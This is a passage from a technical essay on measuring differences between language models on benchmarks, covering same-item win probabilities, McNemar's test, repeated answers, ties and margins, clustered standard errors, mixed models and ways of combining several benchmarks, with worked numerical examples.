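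The identity applies to the estimate but not to its margin of error. Models tend to get the same items right, and a same-item analysis can use this to reduce uncertainty. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that treating the two models' results as unrelated samples raised the number of items needed to detect a difference by a median factor of 2.15. The standard error is also calculated differently from the one in trials. The same-item win probability is 0.5 plus half of a difference that the tester measures directly, item by item, so its standard error is half that of the difference.

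### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, checks whether two proportions measured on the same subjects differ. It uses only the subjects whose two results disagree. If two models are equally accurate, each item on which they disagree is as likely to favour one as the other, so the test checks whether the split is too uneven for a fair coin. The usual approximate version computes (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are now numbers of items, and compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. An exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. Since b equals c exactly when the win probability is 0.5, McNemar's test also tests whether the win probability differs from 0.5.

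Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used it to test whether compressing a model, by storing its numbers with fewer bits, makes the model less accurate. They ran six benchmarks, totalling 25,282 items, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and five of the six on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives some of their counts and the win probabilities calculated from them.

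| Compared with the original model | Only original right | Only other right | Tie | Original's share of wins, ignoring ties | Original's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same model run again | 163 | 168 | 24,951 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| 8B, 8-bit working memory | 1,241 | 1,042 | 22,999 | 0.544 | 0.504 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 22,088 | 0.569 | 0.509 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 485 | 362 | 19,435 | 0.573 | 0.503 |

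In the second row, the difference between the models is small but almost certainly real. The compressed model is only 0.79 percentage points less accurate, and the win probability is 0.504, barely above even. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven in the original's favour would occur less than once in 50,000 times.

The last two rows show the effect of dropping ties. The original model wins about 57% of the disagreements in both, yet compression lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 1.73 points and the 70B model's by only 0.61, because the original and compressed versions disagreed on many more items for the 8B model. In general, win probability − 0.5 = (share of items on which the models disagree) × (win share among those items − 0.5). The win share without ties is useful for testing whether the models differ, but it does not measure how often the choice of model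 will matter to a user.

Two models can also have equal accuracy and still disagree on many items. In another of these comparisons, the original 8B model alone was right on 1,095 items and a compressed version alone on 1,106, so their accuracies were practically equal although they disagreed on 8.7% of items. Similarly, *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* notes that a treatment with no average effect may still help many patients and harm as many others. A trial cannot count these patients directly, whereas a benchmark can count the items that only one model got right.

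When a p-value is close to the conventional cut-off of 0.05, it matters little which side it falls on, because that can depend on the version of the test used. Kotawala compared two models whose accuracies differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 items. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054.

### When models answer each item several times

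So far each model has had one score per item. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt may get a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of items. Testers often reduce prediction noise by running a benchmark several times. Averaging the attempts at each item before averaging over items gives the same mean score as averaging everything at once, but it can greatly change a win probability.

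Suppose model A is right on 6 of its 10 attempts at every item, and model B on 5 of 10. If we compare one random attempt from each model, A wins with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, loses with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and ties otherwise. With a tie counted as half a win, A's win probability is 0.30 + 0.50/2 = 0.55. If we instead average each model's attempts before comparing them, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.5 on every item, and its win probability is 1.0.

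Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that a user who asks each model once gets the better answer from A, with ties counted as half. The second is the share of items on which A is more reliable, however slightly. A reader who mistakes the second for the first will think that A almost never loses to B, when it loses one attempt in five.

With real data, averaging a limited number of attempts gives a result in between, because chance affects the averages too. If A has a 60% chance of being right on any attempt and B a 50% chance, comparing averages gives an expected win probability of 0.55 with one attempt per item, about 0.67 with ten and about 0.92 with a hundred. A win probability based on averages therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester ran, even when the models stay the same.

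This matters when combining benchmarks, because testers repeat small benchmarks more often than large ones. Kübler and colleagues note that in autumn 2025 Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of the mathematics benchmark AIME25 ten times, but the more than 12,000 items of MMLU-Pro only once. Comparing average scores on AIME25 but single answers on MMLU-Pro would tend to make the same advantage look larger on AIME25.

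Averaging each model's scores on an item before comparing them can reverse the result. For example, A might be right 60% of the time and B 50% on each of two items, while on a third A is always wrong and B always right. A's overall accuracy is then 40% and B's is 67%, so comparing single answers gives A a win probability of 0.37. Comparing averages gives 0.67, because A has the higher average on two of the three items. Averages of right-or-wrong scores can fall between 0 and 1, so the identity no longer holds and Hand's paradox is possible again.

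With graded scores, the reversal can happen within a single item. If A scores 6 on 60% of its attempts and 0 on the rest, while B always scores 5, A wins 60% of comparisons between single answers. But A's average is 3.6, so it loses when we compare averages.

For most users, who ask once and use the answer they get, the comparison should be between single answers. Extra attempts still help by reducing prediction noise. One can compare each of A's ten answers with each of B's ten answers to the same item. The item's win fraction is the share of these pairs that A wins, counting each tie as half a win. Averaging these fractions over items gives the overall win probability. In the first example, each item has 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, which again gives 0.55. For right-or-wrong scores, one can skip the counting and compute the item's win fraction as 0.5 plus half of A's average score minus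 B's. If the product takes a majority vote over several answers, the comparison should be between majority votes.

Each item has to remain a single unit of analysis, with one win fraction, because the hundred comparisons on it are not independent. Kübler and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model always repeats the same answer. Further runs then add no information, but a test that counts every run as new data can make any difference look as certain as one likes.

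Testers sometimes try to avoid the problem by turning down the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting, because it can change the scores themselves. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. It can also change a win probability. If A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and B has a 40% chance, the win probability is 0.60. At zero temperature, each model always gives its more likely answer, so A is always right, B is always wrong, and the win probability becomes 1.0.

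### Ties and meaningful differences

An advantage of counting a tie as half a win is that two identical models get 0.5. If ties counted as losses, as in some trial analyses, a model compared with an exact copy of itself would get 0. But half-ties make the win probability harder to read. Greenland and colleagues point out that one can no longer interpret it as a share of patients, and the same is true for items. A win probability of 0.75 may mean that A wins half the items and ties the rest, so that A is never the worse choice, or that A wins three quarters of the items and loses a quarter. Anyone who publishes a win probability should therefore also give the shares of wins, ties and losses.

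On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, two models can tie on more than 90% of items, and medical statisticians disagree about how to present results with so many ties. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* (Scheidegger, Wandel and Mütze, 2026) reports that some argue the win ratio, which leaves out ties, can exaggerate effects. Others find the win odds, which split the ties, hard to interpret and prefer to report the win ratio with the win difference.

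Graded scores have the opposite problem. They may produce hardly any ties, and 0.60 against 0.59 is as much of a win as 0.9 against 0.1. Clinical trials sometimes deal with this by requiring a minimum difference. PARACHUTE-HF, a heart failure trial that Scheidegger and colleagues describe, compared patients first on death, then on hospital admissions, and then on the change in a blood marker, where only a relative change of more than 25% counted as a win or a loss.

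A benchmark could use such a margin too, but the result may depend heavily on it. In the three-item example of Hand's paradox, A is ahead by 0.9 on two items and behind by 2.1 on the third. With any margin below 0.9, A's same-item win probability is 0.67. If a win requires a difference of at least 1, the first two items become ties and the probability drops to 0.33. The tester should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results. It could be the smallest difference users would care about, or one large enough that two runs of the same model usually tie.

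A margin also makes the result depend on the units of the score, which win probabilities were supposed to avoid. Suppose a program originally takes 100 seconds, A cuts that to 5 and B to 10, and a win requires a relative difference of more than 10%. A's running time is half of B's, so A wins. But if the benchmark records the share of time saved, A has 95% and B has 90%, a relative difference of less than 6%, so they tie.

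Margins also stop the rank formula from working, because two scores that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. With a margin of 1, a score of 5.8 ties with both 5.0 and 6.6, but 6.6 beats 5.0, and no single ranking can express that. This is not a problem when two models answer the same items, since the tester can compare their scores on each item directly.

A simpler option is to turn graded scores into passes and fails, for example with a pass mark of 0.5. The identity for right-or-wrong scores then holds again, but a score of 0.51 beats 0.49 and ties with 0.99. This makes sense if the pass mark corresponds to something users care about, such as whether a program runs, but is otherwise hard to justify.

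Requiring a minimum margin for a win can also change the result when models answer each item repeatedly. If one model is right on 6 of 10 attempts at every item and the other on 5, their averages differ by 0.1. A tester who requires a difference of at least 0.2 would count every item as a tie, so the win probability would be 0.5. Without the margin, it would be 1.0 for averages and 0.55 for single answers. To compare two published win probabilities, a reader needs to know whether they refer to single answers or averages, how many attempts each average includes, and what difference counted as a win.

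## How do items that share a source change the interval?

When two models answer the same items, the win probability is the mean of the items' win fractions. Its ordinary standard error is correct only if the items are unrelated. If several items share a passage, the calculation has to total the results for each passage first and then measure how much those totals vary.

### The clustered standard error

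The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the win probability from each item's win fraction.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

In symbols, with w for an item's win fraction, θ for the mean of all the win fractions and n for the number of items,

clustered standard error = √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (w − θ))² ] / n.

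Miller gives this formula for the difference between two models' scores, and it works the same way for win fractions. On right-or-wrong benchmarks, the standard error of the win probability is exactly half that of the score difference.

Here is an invented benchmark with six passages and four questions about each.

| Passage | Wins for A | Ties | Losses | Sum of win fractions | Deviation from 4 × 0.583 | Squared |
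|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.667 | 2.778 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.167 | 1.361 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −0.333 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1.333 | 1.778 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.833 | 3.361 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 9.833 |

The win probability is 14/24, or 0.583. The clustered standard error is √9.833/24, or 0.131, compared with 0.078 from the ordinary formula.

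The clustered formula squares the total deviation for each passage, while the ordinary formula squares each question's deviation separately. Because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, the clustered formula also includes the products of deviations within a passage. If two questions about a passage tend to go the same way, their product tends to be positive and the error grows. If results within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the two formulas nearly agree. If results tend to go opposite ways, the clustered error can be smaller than the ordinary one. The clustered formula assumes that passages are independent of each other, but not that the correlation within a passage has a particular strength or is the same in every passage.

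With only six passages, 0.131 is still a little too small, because the deviations are measured from the mean of those same passages, which lies closer to them than the true value does. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. Here that is 6/5, which raises the standard error to 0.143. When all passages have the same number of questions, you can get the same figure by treating the mean win fraction of each passage (1, 0.875, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125) as one ordinary observation.

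The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters, gives 2.57. (Trials usually subtract two because they estimate a mean for each arm.) The intervals are then:

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clusters | 0.078 | 1.96 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.143 | 2.57 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
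| Clustered, on the logit scale | 0.143 | 2.57 | 0.24 to 0.86 |

Davies Smith and colleagues recommend the logit interval for trials with few clusters, and it seems the best choice here too. Whichever interval is used, these 24 questions give about as much information as seven unrelated ones.

### Why the trial formula gives the wrong error

Davies Smith and colleagues add the variances of the two arms, which is correct only because the arms contain different patients. On a benchmark, whenever A does unusually well against B on a passage, B does unusually badly against A. The two sets of results therefore covary, so adding their variances is incorrect.

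Suppose someone enters the six-passage data into the trial model anyway, with A and B as the two arms. Each question then appears twice, once with A's win fraction and once with B's, which is one minus A's. What happens next depends on how the passages are labelled:

- If A's passages and B's passages count as twelve separate clusters, the software adds two equal variances of 0.143² and reports a standard error of 0.202. This is too large by a factor of √2. Halving it gives 0.101, which is too small by the same factor.
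- If each passage has the same label in both arms, A's and B's win fractions on every passage average exactly 0.5. All six passages then look identical to the model, which estimates the variance between clusters as zero and makes no adjustment. The reported standard error is 0.110, and neither that nor half of it is right.

The solution is to enter each item only once, with A's win fraction.

The cross-item win probability needs a different calculation, because A's win fraction on an item no longer determines B's. This calculation subtracts B's cross-item win fraction on each item from A's, then applies the four steps to these differences and their mean. The result is the standard error of θ and does not need to be halved. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so the trial formula usually makes this interval too wide.

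If the two models answered different passages, the arms are independent and trial methods apply. Sprünken, Mertens and Konietschke (2024), in *A General Framework for the Multiple Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Dependent Replicates*, estimate win probabilities for such data. Their example is a brain disease that doctors grade separately in each half of the brain, so every patient is a cluster of two. The method lets the researcher choose how much weight to give each cluster and each observation within it.

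### Mixed models on benchmark scores

One can also fit a mixed model to the scores themselves. Mandujano Reyes did this for six small open models that had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The first version had a random effect for each subject but none for the questions. It gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference in accuracy between two models, about as large as if the two models had answered different questions. Adding a random effect for each question lowered the standard error to 0.0130. Leaving out the question effect therefore reduced precision as much as dropping almost a third of the questions would.

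The subject effect made so little difference because it is the same for every model. If law questions are hard, they lower both models' scores, and the effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. The software relies on the question effect to account for both models facing the same hard question.

But this larger mixed model still does not adjust the comparison for clustering. The subject and question effects are the same for both AI models, so they cancel in the difference, and the mixed model treats what remains as independent noise. That is why its 0.0130 is so close to the 0.0128 that Mandujano Reyes got from a simple paired test that ignores subjects. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that one AI model is better at law and the other at physics. Mandujano Reyes presents Miller's clustered formula for two AI models as a special case of this mixed model, but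 the algebra supports this only for a single AI model's mean score.

The model needs one more random effect, for each combination of model and subject. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the full formula would be

score ~ model + (1|cluster) + (1|cluster:question) + (1|cluster:model).

For two models it is simpler to use the win fractions, one row per item:

win ~ 1 + (1|cluster).

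The intercept is then the win probability, and the software's standard error applies to it directly. For the six passages, that standard error is 0.143, the same as before.

The mixed model also estimates the intracluster correlation, 0.69 in this example, but it assumes that this correlation is the same in every cluster, and it can fail without an obvious warning. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered right-or-wrong data, the software sometimes estimated both the cluster and the question variance as zero, which removed the clustering from the results. Computing the four-step error as well is therefore a useful check. If the two errors differ a lot, the correlation probably varies between clusters, and the four-step error is safer as long as there are enough clusters.

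### How much clustering matters on real benchmarks

The best-known measurements are Miller's, from 2024. They come from Anthropic models of that time, so newer models could give quite different ratios.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
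| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The errors are in points on a 100-point scale. Cluster size explains part of the pattern, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only three or four.

These ratios apply to one model's average score. They may be a poor guide to win probabilities, because a passage that is hard for both models does not make the same model win every question.

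Clustering can change the result of a comparison. In an invented example from Miller, one model scores 2.7 points lower than another on MGSM, with a clustered interval from 6.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This is a win probability of 0.487, with an interval of 0.470 to 0.504, which includes the 0.5 expected if the models were equal. With Miller's unclustered standard errors and the same correlation between the models, the interval would be 0.477 to 0.496, and the difference would look real because the interval excludes 0.5.

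Kotawala measured the effect on comparisons between the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard, using their answers to all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. The questions were clustered into 14 subjects, with an average of 859 questions each. For each of the nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, Kotawala estimated the intracluster correlation of the score differences. The win fractions have the same correlation because MMLU-Pro answers are either right or wrong.

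The median correlation was only 0.001, but with clusters of 859 questions, even this gives a design effect of 1.88. The design effect was much larger for three pairs of models (6.7, 11.5 and 31.5), in which one model's advantage came mostly from particular subjects.

Kotawala calls a pair *unresolved* if the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. In effect, a pair is resolved only if its gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, which is a stricter test than requiring a 95% interval to exclude "no difference". Kotawala found four of the nine pairs unresolved when treating the questions as unrelated, and six when treating each subject as a cluster. The table shows the two pairs that changed, with win probabilities and intervals calculated from Kotawala's counts and design effects. The clustered intervals use 13 degrees of freedom.

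| Ranks compared | Accuracy gap | Win probability | Ordinary interval | Design effect | Clustered interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 0.533 | 0.529 to 0.537 | 31.5 | 0.506 to 0.560 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 0.509 | 0.505 to 0.514 | 6.7 | 0.496 to 0.522 |

For ranks 4 and 5, the clustered interval still excludes 0.5, so there is evidence of a difference even though the pair counts as unresolved. For ranks 5 and 6, there is no longer evidence of a difference because the clustered interval includes 0.5.

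Kotawala estimates that telling the models ranked 5 and 6 apart would take about 39,000 questions, compared with 5,787 if the questions were unrelated. The larger figure assumes that the number of questions per subject stays the same, so the questions would have to come from about 45 subjects instead of 14. Adding any number of questions on the same 14 subjects would not be enough, because the differences between those subjects would remain and keep the gap between the models below about 1.7 standard errors.

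Fourteen clusters are few for estimating a correlation, so Kotawala checked how stable the result was. Five or six pairs remained unresolved when any one subject was left out, and also in 999 of 1,000 random resamplings of the subjects. The least certain pair was ranks 4 and 5, which was unresolved in only 55% of the resamplings.

### What counts as a cluster?

The number of unresolved pairs depended more on how Kotawala defined the clusters. Splitting every subject in half left five of the nine pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine unresolved. Random groups brought the number back to four, as they should, so they are a useful check that the code works.

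Imagining someone rebuilding the benchmark from scratch helps identify the clusters. Only things they would have to choose anew, rather than keep the same, add uncertainty and can be clusters.

All the questions about one passage clearly belong to one cluster, because a new version of a reading benchmark would have new passages, and users will give the model their own texts.

**Translations** also share a source. MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. A new edition would probably have new problems in the same languages, so each problem and its translations form a cluster. To estimate how the models would compare in a language that the benchmark lacks, one would have to treat languages as the clusters instead, and there are only ten. Allowing for both new problems and new languages requires a method for crossed clusters, which the four steps do not cover.

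Some coding benchmarks take several tasks from the same **repository**. These tasks share conventions and tests, so a model that knows the repository well may win many of them. Most users work on their own code, so for them the repository should be the cluster. This is difficult because a benchmark may draw on only a handful of repositories and take most of its tasks from one or two.

Whether subjects should widen the interval depends on what the comparison is meant to cover. If it covers only these 14 subjects in this mix, the subjects are fixed, and one model's strength in law is part of the answer rather than a source of error. The ordinary interval of 0.529 to 0.537 for ranks 4 and 5 is then about right, unless the questions have some other source in common. If MMLU-Pro stands in for academic subjects in general, including ones it does not contain, the wider interval of 0.506 to 0.560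 is appropriate. A report should state which comparison its interval is for.

Difficulty levels are a bad choice of cluster because they come from the results. Kotawala grouped the questions by the ten models' average accuracy. Every comparison is a tie on questions that all ten models get right or all ten get wrong, so the wins and losses collect in the middle groups. Results within a group are then alike because of how the groups were made, not because the questions share a source.

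Clusters can also sit inside larger ones. A benchmark may have several questions per chapter, several chapters per book, and several attempts at each question. If the books are independent, clustering by book takes care of everything inside them, because the four steps allow any kind of dependence within a cluster. The price is fewer clusters and a less reliable standard error. With 200 books that is a good trade, but with five it may not be, and then it is better to show the intervals for both levels. Either way, testers should choose the clusters before they see which choice favours their model. (Sources can also be shared between benchmarks, which becomes important when one combines them.)

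### Clusters of different sizes

As in trials, the result can depend on whether each item or each cluster gets equal weight. Suppose a coding benchmark has 250 tasks from one large project and 25 tasks from each of ten smaller ones. Model A's win fraction is 0.45 on the large project and 0.60 on each of the others. Its win probability is 0.525 if every task gets equal weight and 0.586 if every project does. A developer whose own project is not in the benchmark will probably care more about the second figure, because there is no reason to expect that project to be ten times as likely to resemble the large one as any one of the smaller ones.

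The four steps give the standard error of the average over items, whatever the cluster sizes. The standard error of the average over clusters is the standard deviation of the clusters' mean win fractions divided by the square root of the number of clusters. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that a mixed model gives neither average when results depend on cluster size, and that more data does not remove this bias.

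When cluster sizes are unequal, the usual design effect formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, also gives too low a value if m is the average cluster size. The correct m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of items, which gives large clusters more weight. In the coding example, the average size is 45, but the correct m is 137.5. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 7.8 instead of 3.2. Kotawala's calculation uses the average size, so its design effects are somewhat too low if the subjects differ in size.

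A dominant cluster also makes the standard error unreliable. In the coding example, the large project accounts for 91% of the sum of squares in step 3. The benchmark has eleven repositories, but the standard error for the average over items depends almost entirely on the result from that one. A t distribution with ten degrees of freedom does not correct for this. The best options are to report the large project separately or to use the average over repositories.

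The advice to average probabilities rather than odds also applies to clusters. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a published trial and got odds ratios from 1.38 to 1.83, depending on exactly how they defined the effect. In the six-passage example, the passages' win odds have no finite average, because A won all four questions about passage 1 and its odds there are infinite.

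### When there are only a few clusters

All these intervals rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With clustered data, the number of clusters must be large for this to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the intervals on small benchmarks, using simulated data with known true accuracy. Even with 100 unrelated questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On small benchmarks with clustered questions, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered one contained the true value at the intended rate.

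The only method that did was a Bayesian model with clusters. It gives each passage its own accuracy and assumes that these accuracies scatter around an overall value. The computer draws many combinations of overall accuracy and amount of scatter, weights each by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers on each passage, and resamples them by weight. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled overall accuracies.

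This result is encouraging, but it partly follows from the design of the test. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distributions that their Bayesian model assumed, so its coverage should be right on average. When they repeated the tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

Their clustered test was also about one model's accuracy. They tested comparisons of two models on the same questions too, but those questions were unrelated to one another, so neither test covers a clustered comparison. One could extend the method to win probabilities by giving each passage its own chances of a win, a tie and a loss. This seems the natural approach for benchmarks with fewer than about ten clusters, but it should be tested on simulated data first.

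The *cluster bootstrap* is easier. It draws whole passages at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original benchmark, and calculates the win probability for this new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole passages keeps related questions together, and the method works for statistics that have no simple formula. But the interval can still be too narrow when there are few clusters. For the six passages, the bootstrap standard error, which omits the 6/5 correction, is 0.131, and the interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.83, much narrower than the 0.22 to 0.95 from the t distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks.

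To test only whether the models differ, one can randomly swap the names of A and B for a whole passage at a time. This is the benchmark version of the permutation test for trials. Six passages have 64 possible combinations of swaps, and in 44 of them the win probability is at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.69. Swapping the names on each question separately, which ignores the passages, would give 0.42. With six passages the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, but with five it is 0.06, so the result could not fall below 0.05 even if A won every question.

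### Software

The simplest way to get a clustered standard error is to regress the win fractions on a constant in a standard program such as Stata, SAS or R and request *cluster-robust* standard errors, with the passage as the cluster. Miller derives the four-step formula from this kind of regression. Running the six-passage example first shows whether the program corrects for having few clusters. The result is 0.143 with the correction and 0.131 without it.

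*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python package that takes a table with one row per item. Its cluster_ci function does the cluster bootstrap and accepts win fractions as scores. The package's paired tests, including McNemar's, work item by item, so someone who uses cluster_ci with a paired test could report an interval that allows for clusters next to a p-value that does not. Bowyer and colleagues provide their Bayesian methods in another Python package, bayes_evals.

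## How are several benchmarks combined into one figure?

The combined figure is the average of the win probabilities estimated for each benchmark. This differs from the trial method, which first averages each patient's win fractions over all endpoints, because a benchmark item usually has a result on only one benchmark.

The exception is an answer that gets several marks, say for accuracy, clarity and tone. The analyst compares the two models on each criterion and uses the average of the three win fractions as the item's only result. The same applies when models answer the same items under several conditions. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) used the school science questions of ARC-Challenge in three ways: asking for a direct answer, asking the model to reason first, and asking it to reason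 about an Italian machine translation. Entering these as three separate benchmarks would triple the weight of ARC-Challenge and count each question three times as if it were new evidence.

### The estimate and its standard error

Write θₖ for the win probability on benchmark k, SEₖ for its clustered standard error and wₖ for its weight, with weights that add up to 1. Then

global win probability = Σ wₖθₖ,

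and if the errors on different benchmarks are unrelated,

variance = Σ wₖ²SEₖ².

If the benchmarks' errors are correlated, each pair of benchmarks j and k adds 2wⱼwₖ × r × SEⱼ × SEₖ to the variance of the combined figure, where r is the correlation between their errors. With equal weights, this gives the formula Shu and Zou use for trials, which adds the sum of the variances to twice the sum of the covariances and divides the total by the square of the number of endpoints.

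Here is an invented example with three equally weighted benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Win probability | Clustered standard error | 95% interval | Share of the combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.491 to 0.549 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.522 to 0.678 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.020 | 0.441 to 0.519 | 18% |

The global win probability is 1.60/3, or 0.533. Its standard error is √(0.015² + 0.04² + 0.02²)/3, or 0.0157, so the interval is 0.503 to 0.564. The interval excludes 0.5, which is evidence that model A is better on average over these benchmarks.

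Most of the uncertainty comes from benchmark 2. The combined standard error would fall only to 0.0133 if the other two benchmarks were measured perfectly, but to 0.0107 if benchmark 2's standard error alone were halved. The multiplier of 1.96 is appropriate only if benchmark 2 has plenty of clusters. If it had only ten, and the others about a hundred each, the usual Satterthwaite approximation would give about 17 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.11. The lower end of the interval would then be 0.500.

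### Benchmarks that share sources

Now suppose that benchmarks 2 and 3 take their questions from the same documents. If those documents happen to suit A, its results will be too high on both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 to the sum of squared errors, which was 0.002225. The standard error rises to 0.0183 and the interval becomes 0.497 to 0.569, which no longer excludes 0.5. (The errors can be positively correlated even though A is ahead on one benchmark and behind on the other.)

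Some benchmarks are openly made from others. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, MATH-500 is a selection from MATH, and GPQA-Diamond is a selection from GPQA. The Harbor Index, a benchmark for AI agents, draws on 29 other benchmarks, so averaging it with one of those may count some tasks twice. Other benchmarks may contain overlapping questions that are harder to spot. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of 54 merged benchmarks and a tool that removes duplicates and near-duplicates from it.

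If two benchmarks contain the same question, the simplest solution is to delete it from one of them. If they have different questions on the same source, one can extend the method for clustered errors across benchmarks:

1. Subtract each benchmark's win probability from the win fractions of its items.
2. Multiply each result by the benchmark's weight and divide it by the benchmark's number of items.
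3. Add up these values for each source, including its items in all benchmarks.
4. Square the totals, add up the squares and take the square root.

The result is the standard error of the global win probability, including the covariances. If no two benchmarks share a source, it equals the error from the simple formula. The items' sources can be hard to identify because many benchmarks do not label them.

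Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if they share no sources and their errors from drawing items are unrelated, because models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at another. Similarity in rankings therefore does not measure r. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) calls this similarity performance overlap, defined as the rank correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks, and distinguishes it from overlap in the text of the questions. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that its benchmarks were more closely related than the usual way of reporting scores assumes, but the same problem limits what one can infer from this about r. The paper also found that results on some items were more closely related than any of the shared abilities it modelled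 could explain. This finding is more relevant to r, because a common source is one possible reason for it.

### A claim about these benchmarks or about new ones?

The intervals so far account for uncertainty from the choice of test items, but not from the choice of benchmarks. Someone who says "A is better than B at office work" usually means office work more broadly than the three benchmarks test it. If these benchmarks are a sample of those that people could have built, the differences between them are also a source of error.

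The usual tests for this situation go back to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006). Machine learning researchers often tried a new algorithm on a dozen or so data sets, and Demšar found that they had no established way to decide whether it was better overall. The tests he recommends use the number of data sets as the sample size, however many examples each one contains. The data sets must be independent, so shared sources are a problem here too.

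Under this approach, the three benchmark results, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.48, are three observations. Their standard deviation is 0.061, which gives a standard error of 0.061/√3 = 0.035. Three observations leave two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30. The interval is about 0.38 to 0.69, five times as wide as before. A might be much better or much worse than B on the next benchmark, and three results are too few to tell.

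This calculation uses only one number per benchmark, as *Time for a change* (2016) points out about the usual tests across data sets. The clustered errors do not appear in it, but they still affect the interval, because imprecise results add to the spread of the observed win probabilities. The variance of the three win probabilities is 0.00373. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 0.00074, leaves 0.00299 for real differences between benchmarks, a standard deviation of about 0.055. The interval would therefore still be about 0.40 to 0.67 even with unlimited items in each of the three benchmarks. Adding benchmarks would narrow it much more than adding items. With the same average and spread, it would take 16 benchmarks for the interval to exclude 0.5.

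Tests that only count wins need several benchmarks too. Demšar describes the sign test, which counts the data sets on which each algorithm does better and splits ties evenly. If A wins on all three benchmarks, the p-value is 0.25, and A would have to win six out of six to get below 0.05. (Demšar's table accepts five out of five, but the exact two-sided p-value for that is 0.06.) Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also considers which differences are larger, but its smallest possible p-value with three benchmarks is also 0.25. For more than two algorithms, Demšar ranks them all together. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows that the result for two algorithms can then depend on which others are in the comparison, so it is better to test two models on their own results.

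The choice of benchmarks can affect a ranking more than the number of items. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, which ranks models by mean win rate across 16 test scenarios. They redrew the scenarios at random and found that a different selection could easily have changed the ranking and the winner, but using only a tenth of the questions in each scenario gave nearly the same ranking.

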